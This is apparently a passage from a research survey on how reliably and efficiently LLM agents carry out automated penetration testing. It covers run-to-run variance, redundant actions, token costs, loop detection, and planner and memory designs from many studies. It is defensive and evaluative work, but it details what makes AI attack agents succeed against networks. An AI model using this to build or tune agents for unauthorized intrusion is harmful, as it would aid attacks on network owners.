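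Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate with one harness from 31 to 20 per cent. Across the 12 set-ups, the gap between the best and worst of ten identical test rounds ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Each round's score is an average across 500 tasks, which hides most of the variation on individual tasks. With the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34 per cent of tasks per attempt at its usual temperature. It solved 53 per cent at least once in five attempts, and 16 per cent all five times.

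Attack runs do not always diverge early in ways that matter. In Erdem's study, Claude's successful runs were essentially the same for the first nine iterations, despite the higher temperature, and differed most at the thirteenth, when the model was choosing what to do after breaking in. GPT-4o-mini's runs began to diverge at the fourth iteration. A model that strongly favors a particular command can word its reasoning differently in each run and still issue that command.

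*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists three possible causes of variation between identical runs: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan. Changes of plan do occur in penetration testing. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* reports that Claude Code scanned every port (the numbered channels on which a machine offers its services) in one session, the 1,000 most common in another, and a list it made up itself in a third. If the only weak service is on an unusual port, that first choice can determine whether the run succeeds.

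Tools and networks also add variation. A command that normally finishes just within a time limit may exceed it when the network is slow, and the agent then has to work without the result. Happe and Cito point out that real exploits can also fail by chance, citing a well-known attack on Windows that often doesn't work and sometimes crashes the target. After a crash, the agent can no longer use that machine as a route to others. Some openings exist only while a scheduled job is running or a user is logged in. Test networks usually leave all this out, so researchers probably measure less variation there than an attacker would meet on a real network.

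### Other studies that repeat their runs

Erdem's results come from one author and one server, and few studies of attacks on whole networks can be used to check them. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested four models on 1,148 practice networks but ran each model only once per network and set of instructions. That is enough to estimate average success well, but not to tell whether a model would break into the same network twice. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports only the best result for each model and agent design in its tests on commercial training networks, so readers can't see how much the results varied.

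*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested much newer models three times on each task and reports "substantial run-to-run variance". On one set of tasks, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 11 per cent of attempts but solved 20 per cent of the tasks at least once, so on the tasks it solved at least once, it succeeded in about 58 per cent of attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts and also solved 20 per cent of the tasks at least once, which gives about 63 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7's scores were 15 and 22 per cent, but they exclude 12 attempts that ended in refusals. The newer models are far more capable than the ones Erdem tested, but they were still inconsistent on harder targets.

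How consistently an agent succeeds seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted planning and scheduling problems three times each. It solved 18 of the 32 easy problems at least once and seven every time. Of the 34 hard problems, it solved 11 at least once and only one every time. Variation can disappear when tasks are easy for the model. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), a Claude model and GPT-4.1 each passed all 18 of their runs, while the older GPT-4o failed in different ways and at different points.

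Runs can also diverge more on longer tasks. *ARIA* (2026), a study of an agent that tests the screens and menus in cars, repeated six scenarios five times each. Scenarios of one to three steps ended the same way every time, while those of more than seven steps were much less stable. The results varied because some runs hit a limit or an error before reaching a verdict, not because the agent contradicted itself about whether a feature worked. Many of Erdem's runs similarly ended before the agent had tried every service.

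Some recent results vary little between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of how quickly agents operate ordinary software, GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks five times each. It solved 42 every time, six never, and two only sometimes. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised its score only from 87.2 to 88.0 per cent. This shows that a language-model agent can be consistent even though its text varies, but the same may not hold in an attack, because these tasks had no defender and no hidden route to discover.

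Some variation between runs is useful to a penetration tester. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), Conde, Mendes and colleagues, most of whom work for the security-testing company Ethiack, ran several agents three times on each of three applications with 108 known weaknesses in total. No agent found all the weaknesses in one run. Merging the three reports from Strix, a harness running Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly doubled the number of weaknesses found, because different runs had explored different parts of the applications. The merged report was still fairly precise. But PentAGI, another harness with the same model, reported so many false findings that its merged report scored worse than its average single report on a measure that weights precision more heavily than coverage. False findings are a bigger problem for a company that wants a list of things to fix, and has to pay someone to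 check every finding, than for an attacker who needs only one way in and can discard the findings that fail.

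## Repeated actions and the time a run takes

In Erdem's study, GPT-4o-mini's average run took about four times as long as qwen's because it used twice as many iterations and each lasted almost twice as long. An agent can lose time both by taking actions that achieve nothing and by choosing slow ones.

### Where the time goes

If an agent takes one action at a time, the length of a run is the time spent on the model, the tools and any waiting (for an overloaded provider, for example), summed over all its actions:

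T = Σ (model inference + tool execution + waiting)

Suppose a run has 20 actions and the model needs three seconds to choose each one. Nineteen of the actions then take ten seconds each, but one broad scan takes five minutes. The run lasts 550 seconds, and the scan accounts for 300 of them. Doubling the model's speed would save only 30 seconds, while a narrower scan that found the same weakness in one minute would save 240.

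Model inference also took up little of the time in Erdem's runs. Claude usually answered in two to five seconds, so one command that reached the harness's five-minute limit took as long as 60 to 150 answers.

Password guessing is one of the slower methods. The harness in *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) gives password-guessing tools 180 seconds and other attack tools 30. The researchers also supplied a short list that included the correct password, because a long search would have tested the guessing tool rather than the agent. An attacker without such a list could spend far longer on this stage.

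Agents can also slow down scans by writing overly complex commands. In *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Somma, Großpointner and colleagues (2026) sometimes saw this happen when they tested agents on a small network of simulated factory robots.

### The cost of a long history

The number of tokens that the model reads grows faster than the number of actions, because the harness sends the history again with every call. If each action adds s tokens, the kth call carries about ks of them, and n calls carry

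s(1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1)/2

In the earlier example, the model read about 5 million tokens over 100 calls. Over 200 calls, it would read about 20 million, so doubling the number of actions roughly quadruples the reading. A redundant action adds more reading the earlier it comes, because its output stays in the history. If it comes tenth out of 100, the model reads that output 90 times.

Caching makes this much cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the start of a request and charges less when the next request starts with the same text. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) ran MAPTA, a penetration-testing system, with GPT-5 on 104 web puzzles. It read about 54 million input tokens, and 94 per cent came from the cache at a tenth of the normal price. The whole test cost $21.38 and would have cost about $78 without the discount. The 1.1 million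 output tokens were 2 per cent of all tokens but accounted for half the cost.

This discount lowers the cost of a run, but the cost still grows quadratically with the number of calls. The run of 100 calls now costs as much as reading 595,000 tokens at full price, and the run of 200 calls costs 3.7 times as much. The history still takes up the same amount of the context window. If the harness rewrites an early part of the history to save space, the provider has to reprocess everything after the change.

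Erdem's harness avoided the problem for three of the four models by sending only about the last five exchanges. The total text the model reads then grows in proportion to the number of actions, but the agent may repeat work that it can no longer see.

### Which actions are redundant

An action is redundant if it yields neither new information nor new access, given what the run has already established. There are several causes:

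- The agent issues exactly the same command again, although nothing has changed that could affect the result.
- It makes the same attempt in different words or with a different tool. A program that looks for identical commands will miss this.
- It rediscovers a fact that it has forgotten, for example by scanning a machine whose earlier results have dropped out of the history.
- It keeps trying a method that cannot work, such as an attack on software that the target does not run.
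- It continues after reaching the goal, as GPT-4o-mini did in 49 of Erdem's runs.

The causes of repetition can overlap, and the command log often doesn't show which one applies. An agent that scans the same machine twice may have lost the result of the first scan, or it may have had the result but failed to find a better next step. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey, mentions a model that often repeated commands for listing what was on a network and made poor use of the weaknesses it found, but either cause could explain this.

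Some repeats are useful. A command that failed because of a network fault may work the second time. The same scan run from a newly captured machine can reveal systems that the first machine couldn't reach. An agent may also check that a stolen password still works before relying on it in the next stage of the attack. To tell these from redundant repeats, a researcher has to know what could have changed since the first attempt.

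A failed action isn't necessarily redundant. When an agent first fails to exploit a service, it learns that the method probably doesn't work there, but by the tenth identical attempt it is usually learning nothing new.

### How wasted actions become failed runs

A simple model shows how redundancy affects the length of a run. Let m be the number of useful actions that the attack requires, t the average time per action, and r the share of all actions that are redundant. In a run of n actions, n(1 − r) are useful. The agent therefore needs n = m/(1 − r) actions, and the run takes

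T = mt/(1 − r)

The table uses m = 16 and t = 30 seconds, which are close to Erdem's figures of 16.1 iterations on average for Claude's successful runs and about 30 seconds per iteration for GPT-4o-mini. Claude's average probably includes some redundant iterations. The fourth column assumes each action adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The last column gives the probability of finishing within Erdem's cap of 25 actions if each action is independently redundant with probability r.

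| Redundant share r | Actions needed | Time | Tokens read | Chance of finishing within 25 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8 minutes | 136,000 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 minutes | 210,000 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 16 minutes | 528,000 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 40 minutes | 3.2 million | under 0.01% |

The damage accelerates as r rises. An increase from 0 to 0.2 costs two minutes, while an increase from 0.5 to 0.8 costs 24.

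Under a cap of 25 actions, the agent can take nine redundant ones and still succeed. If the redundant share r were the same in every run, the agent would always succeed up to r = 1 − 16/25 = 0.36 and always fail above that. In practice the share varies from run to run, so the success rate falls more gradually, as the last column shows. An agent can therefore have all the knowledge the attack requires and still fail because it wasted too many actions. A test that reports only success or failure would make this look like a lack of skill.

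In the model, redundant actions take as long as useful ones, an assumption that can be badly wrong. At r = 0.5, the 16 useful actions take eight minutes. If the 16 redundant ones are commands that fail within five seconds, the whole run takes a little over nine minutes. If they are three-minute attempts at password guessing, it takes 56 minutes. A count of repeated commands is therefore a poor measure of lost time unless researchers also record how long each command ran.

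It also assumes that waste is spread evenly through the run. An agent may work efficiently for ten actions and then get stuck in a loop. If it never gets out, raising the cap will not help.

### Simulations with a known shortest path

Researchers can measure wasted moves most easily in a simulated network, where they can work out the shortest route to the goal. *Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such simulation, NetSecGame. The attacker starts on one machine in a small company's network and must find a particular piece of data and send it to an outside server. It can make five types of move, such as scanning a network or searching a machine for data. The addresses and the location of the data change between runs.

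With a limit of 60 moves, GPT-4 reached the goal in all 30 runs on the smaller of two networks. The score for a win is 100 minus the number of moves, so its average score of 83.1 means it took 16.9 moves on average. On the larger network, which has more office computers, it also won every run and averaged 22.9 moves. *Hackphyr* (Rigaki, Catania and Garcia, 2024), a later study that used the same simulation, reports that the shortest route on both networks is five moves.

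The 12 extra moves in GPT-4's 17-move run were not necessarily wasted, because an attacker can follow the five-move route only if it knows or correctly guesses where the data is. Otherwise it has to search, and searching an empty server at least rules that server out. The harness for NetSecGame's agents marks a move as useful only if it adds to the list of known machines, services and data, so it doesn't give credit for a search that finds nothing new.

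GPT-4 took more than three times as many moves as the shortest route on the smaller network, but human players are a better comparison. Eight people with varying knowledge of security played 22 sessions on that network and averaged 17.7 moves, slightly more than GPT-4. The test was informal, and some players had learned the network's patterns from earlier sessions.

A tight limit on moves still lowered GPT-4's win rate. With a limit of 30, it won only 80 per cent of its runs on the smaller network, although it averaged far fewer than 30 moves when the limit was higher.

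The *Hackphyr* study added a harder network, on which the attacker has to take over one server to reach the next and needs at least eight moves. It compared GPT-4 with Hackphyr, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for NetSecGame. Both had up to 100 moves. GPT-4 won 82 per cent of its runs and Hackphyr 50 per cent. (The paper gives 150 runs per model, but GPT-4's exact rate of 82.35 per cent is not a possible share of 150, so it probably made fewer.)

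Judging from the scores, GPT-4's wins took about 56 moves on average and Hackphyr's about 30. These averages leave out the lost runs, which all went to the limit. When those runs are included, GPT-4 was more efficient, using about 77 moves per win compared with about 128 for Hackphyr.

The clearest evidence on repetition comes from two agents in the 2023 study that used no language model. Both picked at random from the valid moves, but one never made the same move twice. With up to 60 moves on the smaller network, the agent that could repeat moves won 13 per cent of its runs and the other won 55 per cent. On the larger network, the rates were 19 and 41 per cent. Since the ban on repeats was the only difference between the agents, it must have caused the improvement.

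The effect on a language-model agent would probably be smaller, because there was usually some reason for GPT-4's next move, whereas an agent that chooses at random repeats itself constantly. A ban on repeats was also unusually safe in these tests, because the researchers had set every valid move to succeed on the first try.

Repetition can also get an attacker caught. NetSecGame has an optional defender that may end the run when the attacker repeats a move too often or makes too many scans in a row. With the defender on, GPT-4's success rate fell from 100 to 83 per cent on the smaller network and to 50 per cent on the larger one. Some of this loss came from GPT-4 scanning one machine after another, which can set off the defender even when no move is redundant. The prompt also had no instruction to avoid detection.

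Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, another simulation, gives a more direct view of excess moves because one of its networks is a simple chain. The attacker finds a password on one machine, uses it to enter the next, and carries on to the end. Zhang, Côté and colleagues (2025), in *DefenderBench*, report that four models took over all 12 machines in every run, within a limit of 100 moves:

| Model | Average moves to take the whole chain |
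|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 43.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3 |

Llama finished in 24 moves in three of its runs, the fewest that Zhang and colleagues mention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed more than twice as many on average. A chain leaves little to search for, so wasted moves probably explain more of the gap here than in NetSecGame. But Zhang and colleagues don't sort the extra moves by type, and some may have been reasonable attempts that failed.

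Llama's efficiency did not carry over to a less regular network, where it took over only a third of the machines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over all of them in an average of 75 moves.

### Repetition on real software

On real software, researchers have more often described repetition than counted it. Somma and colleagues tested HackSynth, an existing system that uses one model to plan the attack and another to summarise the results. The agent had to find the six machines on a robot network, identify the service that coordinates the robots, list its message channels and read a message. The researchers tried four planning models and gave each five attempts at every task. Llama 3.3 70B found the machines every time and the service four times. The other three models each found the machines four times and the service between zero and two times. No model listed the channels or read a message.

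HackSynth sometimes repeated similar scans instead of changing its approach. The scans often covered only the most commonly used ports, and repeating such a scan could not find the robots' service, which was on a different port. This suggests that blocking the repeats would not have been enough, because the agent also had to widen the scan.

The researchers then tested their own system, which records each machine, attempt and outcome in a shared map of the network. With Llama as the planner, it completed all four tasks in all five runs. They argue that the map reduces redundant exploration, but they didn't count redundant actions with and without it. Their system also used fixed rules to recognise some results, and a human switched it from scanning to attacking. The other three models still did poorly with the map. DeepSeek-V3.2 identified the service once in five runs, and Gemma 3 27B and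 Hermes 2 Pro 8B never did.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of memory more directly. APT-Agent, which ran on GPT-4o, attacked seven services on a deliberately vulnerable machine, ten times each. It had to break in and retrieve a file, with at most 30 iterations for each stage of the attack. A memory module kept a short log of every command and whether it had succeeded. The agent retrieved the file in 59 of 70 runs (84 per cent) with the module, compared with 46 of 70 (66 per cent) without it. If the module made no difference, a gap that large would occur only one or two per cent of the time.

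The module probably helped by preventing repeats, but the log also reminded the agent of what had worked, which may have helped too. The researchers attribute one of the complete system's 11 failures to an endless series of duplicate commands. Two others happened because the agent broke in but couldn't connect to the session it had opened. The researchers don't explain the remaining eight.

A smaller test compared four forms of memory over five runs each and measured the share of duplicate commands. The last column of the table applies that share to a full stage of 30 iterations, with one command per iteration.

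| What the agent could see | Duplicate commands | Successful runs out of 5 | Non-duplicate commands in 30 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of commands and outcomes | 16.7% | 5 | 25 |
| Full conversation | 40.5% | 2 | 18 |
| Interpreted results only | 49.2% | 2 | 15 |
| Regular summaries | 68.8% | 1 | 9 |

Two in five commands from the agent with the full conversation were still repeats, although all its earlier attempts should have been available to it, so forgetting can't explain all the repeats. A short list of failures may be easier for a model to use than the same facts scattered through pages of tool output. Summaries did worst, probably because they left out which commands had already failed.

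These figures fit with repetition causing failure, but failure can also lead to repetition, because a run that is failing for some other reason lasts longer and gives the agent more chances to repeat itself. Five runs per design are also too few to rank the three weaker forms of memory.

Li and colleagues also report that, on one service, the log reduced the final stage from an average of 52 iterations to three. The average of 52 is hard to accept because the harness was supposed to stop every stage at 30 iterations.

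Some of APT-Agent's wasted actions were calls to attack modules that did not exist. In tests with and without the system's components, GPT-4o called 53 modules, 16 of which were invented. A separate component looked for the closest real name and corrected ten of the 16. Without this component, the success rate fell from 84 to 71 per cent. Better memory might stop an agent from calling the same invented module twice, but it wouldn't prevent the first call.

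### Why failed runs use more

David and Gervais found that MAPTA's failed attempts took much longer and cost much more than its successful ones. MAPTA solved 80 of the 104 puzzles. The median successful attempt took 96 seconds and cost $0.073, while the median failure took 509 seconds and cost $0.357. They also calculated the correlation between success and each kind of resource, on a scale from −1 to +1. A negative value means that attempts that used more of the resource were less likely to succeed.

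| Resource | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | −0.66 |
| Cost | −0.61 |
| Tokens | −0.59 |
| Time | −0.56 |

Repeated actions could produce these correlations, but so could differences in puzzle difficulty. Suppose an agent never repeats itself and has a limit of 40 tool calls per puzzle. It solves eight easy puzzles in ten calls each. Two hard puzzles have hundreds of plausible approaches, and the agent tries 40 different ones on each without success. The correlation between tool calls and success is exactly −1, although none of the 160 calls was redundant.

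Failed attempts often continue until they hit a limit, so they would tend to be longer than successful ones even if all the puzzles were equally hard. David and Gervais say that the correlations probably reflect difficulty rather than any harm from using more resources.

The figures are still useful for deciding when to stop a run. David and Gervais suggest giving up after about 40 tool calls, $0.30 or 300 seconds without significant progress. About 95 per cent of the successful attempts used no more than 40 calls, so a strict limit of 40 would have lost around four of the 80 solved puzzles. An operator with many targets might accept that loss, but the limit would be a bad rule for someone who cares about one target and expects it to be hard.

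None of these studies isolates the effect of redundant actions on completion time. The results for the two random agents come closest, but they measure wins within a limit, and neither agent used a language model. A proper test would run the same model many times against the same target, with the harness blocking redundant actions in half of the runs. It would then compare the share of all runs, including failures, that had succeeded by each minute. The formula T = mt/(1 − r) shows how much time redundancy could add, but there are no good measurements of the actual effect.

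### Loop detection

A harness can compare each new action with recent ones and intervene when too many are alike. It might warn the model, refuse the command, end the run or raise the temperature so that the model is more likely to choose a different action. Erdem's harness used warnings in every run, so the study can't show whether they helped.

*Out of the Cage* tested an agent that raised the temperature. The researchers had noticed that GPT-3.5 got stuck and repeated many of its moves, and with a basic harness it won none of its 30 runs on the smaller network. A second harness raised the temperature as the number of recent repeats increased, and GPT-3.5 won eight runs out of 30. With the same change, GPT-4 went from winning essentially every run to winning only 13 of 30. (Limits on requests to OpenAI had interrupted two of GPT-4's earlier runs.)

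Higher temperatures may have led GPT-4 to replace good moves with unlikely ones. But the second harness also changed the agent's memory, by listing repeated moves separately and showing how often the agent had made each one. If GPT-4 rarely repeated itself, the temperature would seldom have risen, and the new memory format might be the cause. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes, but it shows that a remedy for a weak model's loops can make a stronger model perform much worse.

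A third design did not change the temperature. Before each move, it prompted the model to list the information it had and the actions that information allowed, and it marked each earlier move as useful or not. GPT-3.5 won ten of 30 runs with this design, and GPT-4 won all of them. GPT-4 also needed fewer moves, averaging 17 against about 22 with the basic harness. However, each move took two calls to the model, so a run needed about 34 calls instead of 22. The design could still save time on a real network if the moves it avoided were slow scans.

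Detection can also block useful repeats. Suppose an attack requires five actions in a row, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing because of a temporary fault. If the harness blocks all repeats and there is no other route, all five actions succeed only 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5). Allowing one retry of each action raises this to 95 per cent (0.99^5) and adds about one action every two runs.

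Similar wording also doesn't reliably show that two actions are redundant. Two password guesses may differ by one character and still be separate attempts, while two scans with different tools may look nothing alike and return the same results. A detector that compares wording would block the guesses if it were strict and miss the repeated scan if it were lenient.

The harness would work better if it checked whether anything had changed since the last attempt. For example, it could allow another scan after the agent has captured a new machine, but refuse one from the same place with the same access. This is easy in NetSecGame, where the program keeps a complete list of what the attacker has found. On a real network, the harness has to build that list from the output of dozens of tools, and if it misses a new password, it may refuse a login attempt with that password.

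## Planning, memory and the choice to abandon a path

After each result, an agent has to decide whether to go deeper along the same path, try another or stop. An agent that switches too readily may abandon an attack that needed one more attempt, while one that persists too long can use up its budget on a path that will not work.

A simple calculation shows how failures should affect the choice. Let q be the initial probability that a path can work at all, and s the chance that a single attempt succeeds if it can. After k failed attempts, the probability that the path can work is

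q(1 − s)^k ÷ [q(1 − s)^k + 1 − q]

Suppose a path has a 50 per cent chance of being workable (q = 0.5) and each attempt on a workable path has a 40 per cent chance of success (s = 0.4). The first attempt then has a 20 per cent chance of success. After two failures the next attempt has a chance of about 11 per cent, and after three about 7 per cent. If another path offers 10 per cent per attempt and attempts there take as long, the agent should switch after the third failure. If attempts differ in length, it should compare the chance of success per minute. A new finding can also make an abandoned path worth trying again, since a stolen password may open a login that the agent had given up on.

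In practice the agent doesn't know q or s. A fixed limit, such as the 40 tool calls David and Gervais suggest, requires neither value, but it also ignores what the agent has found. Human testers estimate the odds from experience. Deng and colleagues argue that agents lack this ability, and that this explains most of the failures that better tools can't fix.

### Capability gaps and planning failures

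Deng and colleagues examined the records of 200 failed runs, 40 from each of the five systems they had compared. Two researchers classified the failures independently and then settled their disagreements. They attributed 42 per cent of the failures to capability gaps and 58 per cent to planning.

An agent has a capability gap when it has the right idea but can't carry it out. For example, it may name the right kind of attack but call the tool incorrectly. Missing tools and faulty commands accounted for 26 per cent of all failures, and misread output or missing knowledge for 16 per cent. Better tools should fix these. When the researchers gave PentestGPT the documentation it lacked, it solved 38 per cent of web puzzles, up from 27 per cent.

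In a planning failure, the agent has already used its tools successfully but loses its way. There were four types:

| Planning failure | Share of all failures | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 18% | The agent loses a password or other finding before it needs it |
| Premature commitment | 16% | It goes deep along one path before looking for easier ones |
| Too much exploration | 12% | It keeps gathering information and never attacks |
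| Broken chains | 12% | It completes separate stages but fails to connect them |

The overall split depends heavily on the mix of targets. Better tools would have fixed 68 per cent of failures on the short web puzzles but 21 per cent on the five-machine network. The paper describes the sample as proportional across the three kinds of target, but 104 of the 118 targets were web puzzles (counting the network as one). If puzzles had made up that share of the failed runs, better tools would have fixed at least 60 per cent of all failures instead of 42. The sample therefore seems to have given the longer targets extra weight. The contrast between short and long attacks is more informative than the overall 58 per cent of failures that would have persisted, which is not a general rate for penetration testing.

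### Estimating how hard a path is

According to Deng and colleagues, the planning failures have a common cause, which is that the agent can't tell whether a path needs three more steps or 30. Their own system, PentestGPT v2, estimates the difficulty of each path from four signals:

- the number of steps that seem to remain
- the strength of the evidence, with a password that works counting for more than a guess based on a software version
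- the share of the context window already in use
- the success rate of earlier attempts on the same path

The system combines these into one score. It gathers more information when a path looks hard, attacks when the path looks easy, and lets the language model decide in between. It drops a path that still looks very hard after several attempts, but reconsiders it if it finds a new password. It also stores its findings in a database outside the conversation and mainly shows the model those relevant to the current path.

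A pilot study of step estimates weakens the claim that agents can't judge difficulty. GPT-4o's estimates of how many steps remained were off by an average of 4.2, but it ranked the paths fairly well: its ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the true one. GPT-4o was already an old model at the time. The problem may be less that models can't compare paths than that most harnesses don't prompt them to or don't use the answer.

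On the 13 single machines, PentestGPT v2 explored 7.8 paths per machine, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT, and went 5.1 steps along a path before switching, compared with 12.4. On the five-machine network, it captured the same four machines in all three runs, both with GPT-5.2 and with Claude Opus 4.5. Four older systems run with the same models captured at most two. A typical run on the network took 234 model calls and about three hours, and cost $28.50. PentestGPT v2 made 18 per cent more calls than the older systems and captured twice as many machines.

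The researchers also built the system up one part at a time, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

| Set-up | Web puzzles solved | Single machines captured (of 13) | Network machines captured (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with basic access to a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Adding better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Adding the difficulty score and search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Adding the external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

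The tools helped most on the puzzles and not at all on the network, as expected from the failure analysis. Planning and memory each raised the network result by one machine, but memory was always added last, so the table doesn't show how it would perform without the planner.

In the first row, the four older systems, run with the same model, solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the puzzles and captured seven to nine single machines and one or two network machines. A basic loop did about as well as the products of two years of specialised engineering. The newer planning and memory still improved on the basic loop, so a better model had made some aids redundant but not others.

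Deng and colleagues also report that difficulty estimates cut the rate of planning failures from 58 to 27 per cent and left capability gaps unchanged. If the percentages mean that 42 of every 100 formerly failed runs still fail through capability gaps and 27 through planning, the other 31 must now succeed. Planning would then account for 27 of the 69 remaining failures, or 39 per cent. This would be a large improvement, but readers can't check it because the introduction gives the figures without a table of results.

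One of the paper's examples also does not fit neatly into either category. On a hard machine, the original PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and failed 47 times to recover the originals. It never considered that the login check itself might be faulty. PentestGPT v2 gave up on the passwords sooner and found the fault, with help from a knowledge base document on that kind of fault. The original PentestGPT planned badly, but it may also have lacked the knowledge to see the alternative.

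An agent can also fail by abandoning a path too early. The only single machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to compromise used a custom communication format with no public documentation. The system dropped the correct path after three failed attempts. Its score can't distinguish an impossible path from one that needs an original idea. In a 2025 competition on newly released machines with no public solutions, it captured all eight rated easy or medium and two of the three rated hard, but neither of the two in the top category. On the five-machine network, it identified the attack on the last machine but ran out of tokens before completing it.

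### A planner outside the model

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* describes CHECKMATE, a system in which a classical planner does much of the planning instead of the language model. A classical planner is a program that works from a list of known facts and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are true afterwards. An attack on a web application, for example, might require that the agent has identified the application and its version. The planner can link actions into long chains without losing track, because the effects of one action meet the preconditions of the next.

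Classical planners normally need to know every effect in advance, and a tester can't know what a scan will find. CHECKMATE therefore leaves some effects blank until it has the result. The work is divided as follows:

1. The planner lists the actions that the known facts allow.
2. The language model chooses one of them.
3. An agent carries it out, following a prepared outline of the command.
4. Fixed rules or a language model turn the output into new facts for the planner.

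The model still makes the final choice. The planner ensures that it sees all the listed options and doesn't repeat finished work.

The baseline was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of seven existing systems on 120 targets, each containing one vulnerable application. CHECKMATE gained a user's session on 88 per cent of the targets, and the paper reports that it improved success rates over Claude Code by more than 20 per cent. On 20 targets that both systems could solve, CHECKMATE averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes, which was 53 per cent less money and 54 per cent less time than Claude Code. That implies about $1.45 and 17 minutes for the baseline. In the repeat test, CHECKMATE succeeded in all three attempts on every task, while Claude Code did so on 75 per cent of tasks. CHECKMATE's costs also varied less than a third as much as Claude Code's, relative to the mean for each system.

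The savings cover only targets that both systems could solve. If Claude Code failed more often on the other targets and those failed runs were long, the saving per success across all targets would be larger.

In one case, CHECKMATE took three steps and Claude Code took 26. Claude Code's first scans failed because it hadn't used the necessary permissions. Instead of correcting this, it wrote its own scanning programs, then repeatedly switched between ways of attacking the application. But the step counts exaggerate the difference, because a single CHECKMATE step can include a full scan and several follow-up checks.

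CHECKMATE's advantage may not come from its planner alone. It also has a large library of prepared actions, which prevents faulty commands and gives the agent specialised tools that it might not think to use. The researchers gave Claude Code a searchable collection of documents about such tools, and separately had it keep a structured plan in a file. According to the paper, both changes could improve efficiency, but CHECKMATE remained the cheapest and fastest. The researchers did not test a version with the prepared actions but no planner, which would have been the clearest way to isolate the planner's effect. The targets were also short, and Deng and colleagues found that tools were the most important factor on short targets.

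### Planning with larger actions

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) divides the work the opposite way. The language model plans by choosing among five broad tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain more privileges, search for information and copy data out. Ordinary programs then handle the details of each task. Other programs keep a database of the network, suggest possible routes through it and maintain access to captured machines.

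The design came from a study of failures on ten simulated company networks. The strongest existing set-up was a language model with a command line and a prompt written with an expert. Depending on the model and network, 47 to 90 per cent of its tasks were irrelevant to a successful attack, and it carried out 6 to 41 per cent of its tasks incorrectly. If a mistake kept it out of one machine, it could miss everything beyond that machine. Long output was also a problem. In one run the history reached 54,000 tokens after 108 commands, and a single command had returned over 30,000 characters of file names.

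Incalmo captured at least one key file or machine in 37 of 40 networks, each with 22 to 50 machines, while the command-line set-up did so in three. Both used Claude Sonnet 4. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15. These figures count networks rather than runs, so they don't show how often a repeated attack would succeed.

In one run, on a network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax, Incalmo took control of a web server that turned out to be a dead end. It abandoned that server for a second one and found login details for the databases. Its earlier discoveries were still in its stored record of the network, so the failed attempt took some time but didn't disrupt the rest of the attack.

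This success seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that better tools gave no benefit on a network, probably because "tools" covers different things in the two studies. Deng and colleagues' tools could also combine several commands into one action, but they were tested without the planner and external memory. Incalmo combined its larger actions with a database of the network and suggested routes. Its success on 37 networks is therefore evidence for the whole combination and doesn't show that execution was the only obstacle.

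Singer and colleagues found that these larger actions mattered more than the size of the model. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, could attack most of the networks with Incalmo. But the attacks relied on known weaknesses, and nobody defended the networks. Anthropic, which employs one of the researchers, notes that the team built some of the tools with these test networks in mind and that real networks would require new tools.

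### Whether memory is the obstacle

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tried to break such packages into parts. They studied three systems that divide the work among several modules, and added five functions:

- a shared memory of earlier results
- structured messages between modules
- a check that a tool is needed before the agent uses it
- replanning after a partial failure
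- monitoring of the network in real time

The table gives the percentage of subtasks completed without the additions and the gain, in percentage points, that the paper attributes to each.

| System | Without additions | Shared memory | Messages | Tool check | Replanning | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | 12.3 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 | 5.0 |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | 13.7 | 16.2 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
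| PenHeal | 52.1% | 4.2 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 20.3 | 5.0 |

Replanning has the largest gain for two of the three systems. However, every row adds up to exactly 100, which would require the five functions to fix separate sets of failures that together cover every failure. This rarely happens in practice, since a shared memory and messages between modules, for instance, should often prevent the same mistake. The figures look more like a division of the original failures among five causes than measurements of five improvements, so they are weak evidence of how much any one function would help.

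The paper's analysis of loops fits better with the other studies. Huang and colleagues attribute 68 per cent of looping failures to the lack of a clear stopping condition, 22 per cent to modules not sharing information, and 10 per cent to a habit of repeating safe steps. On this account, agents repeat actions more often because they fail to decide when to stop than because they fail to remember.

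In September 2026, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues tested memory directly in *Big Enough to Break Out* by adding a record of what the agent had already explored to two generations of PentestGPT. The agent could consult this record before choosing its next task. In the older generation, a human carried out the commands chosen by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The newer one ran autonomously with Claude Opus 4.8.

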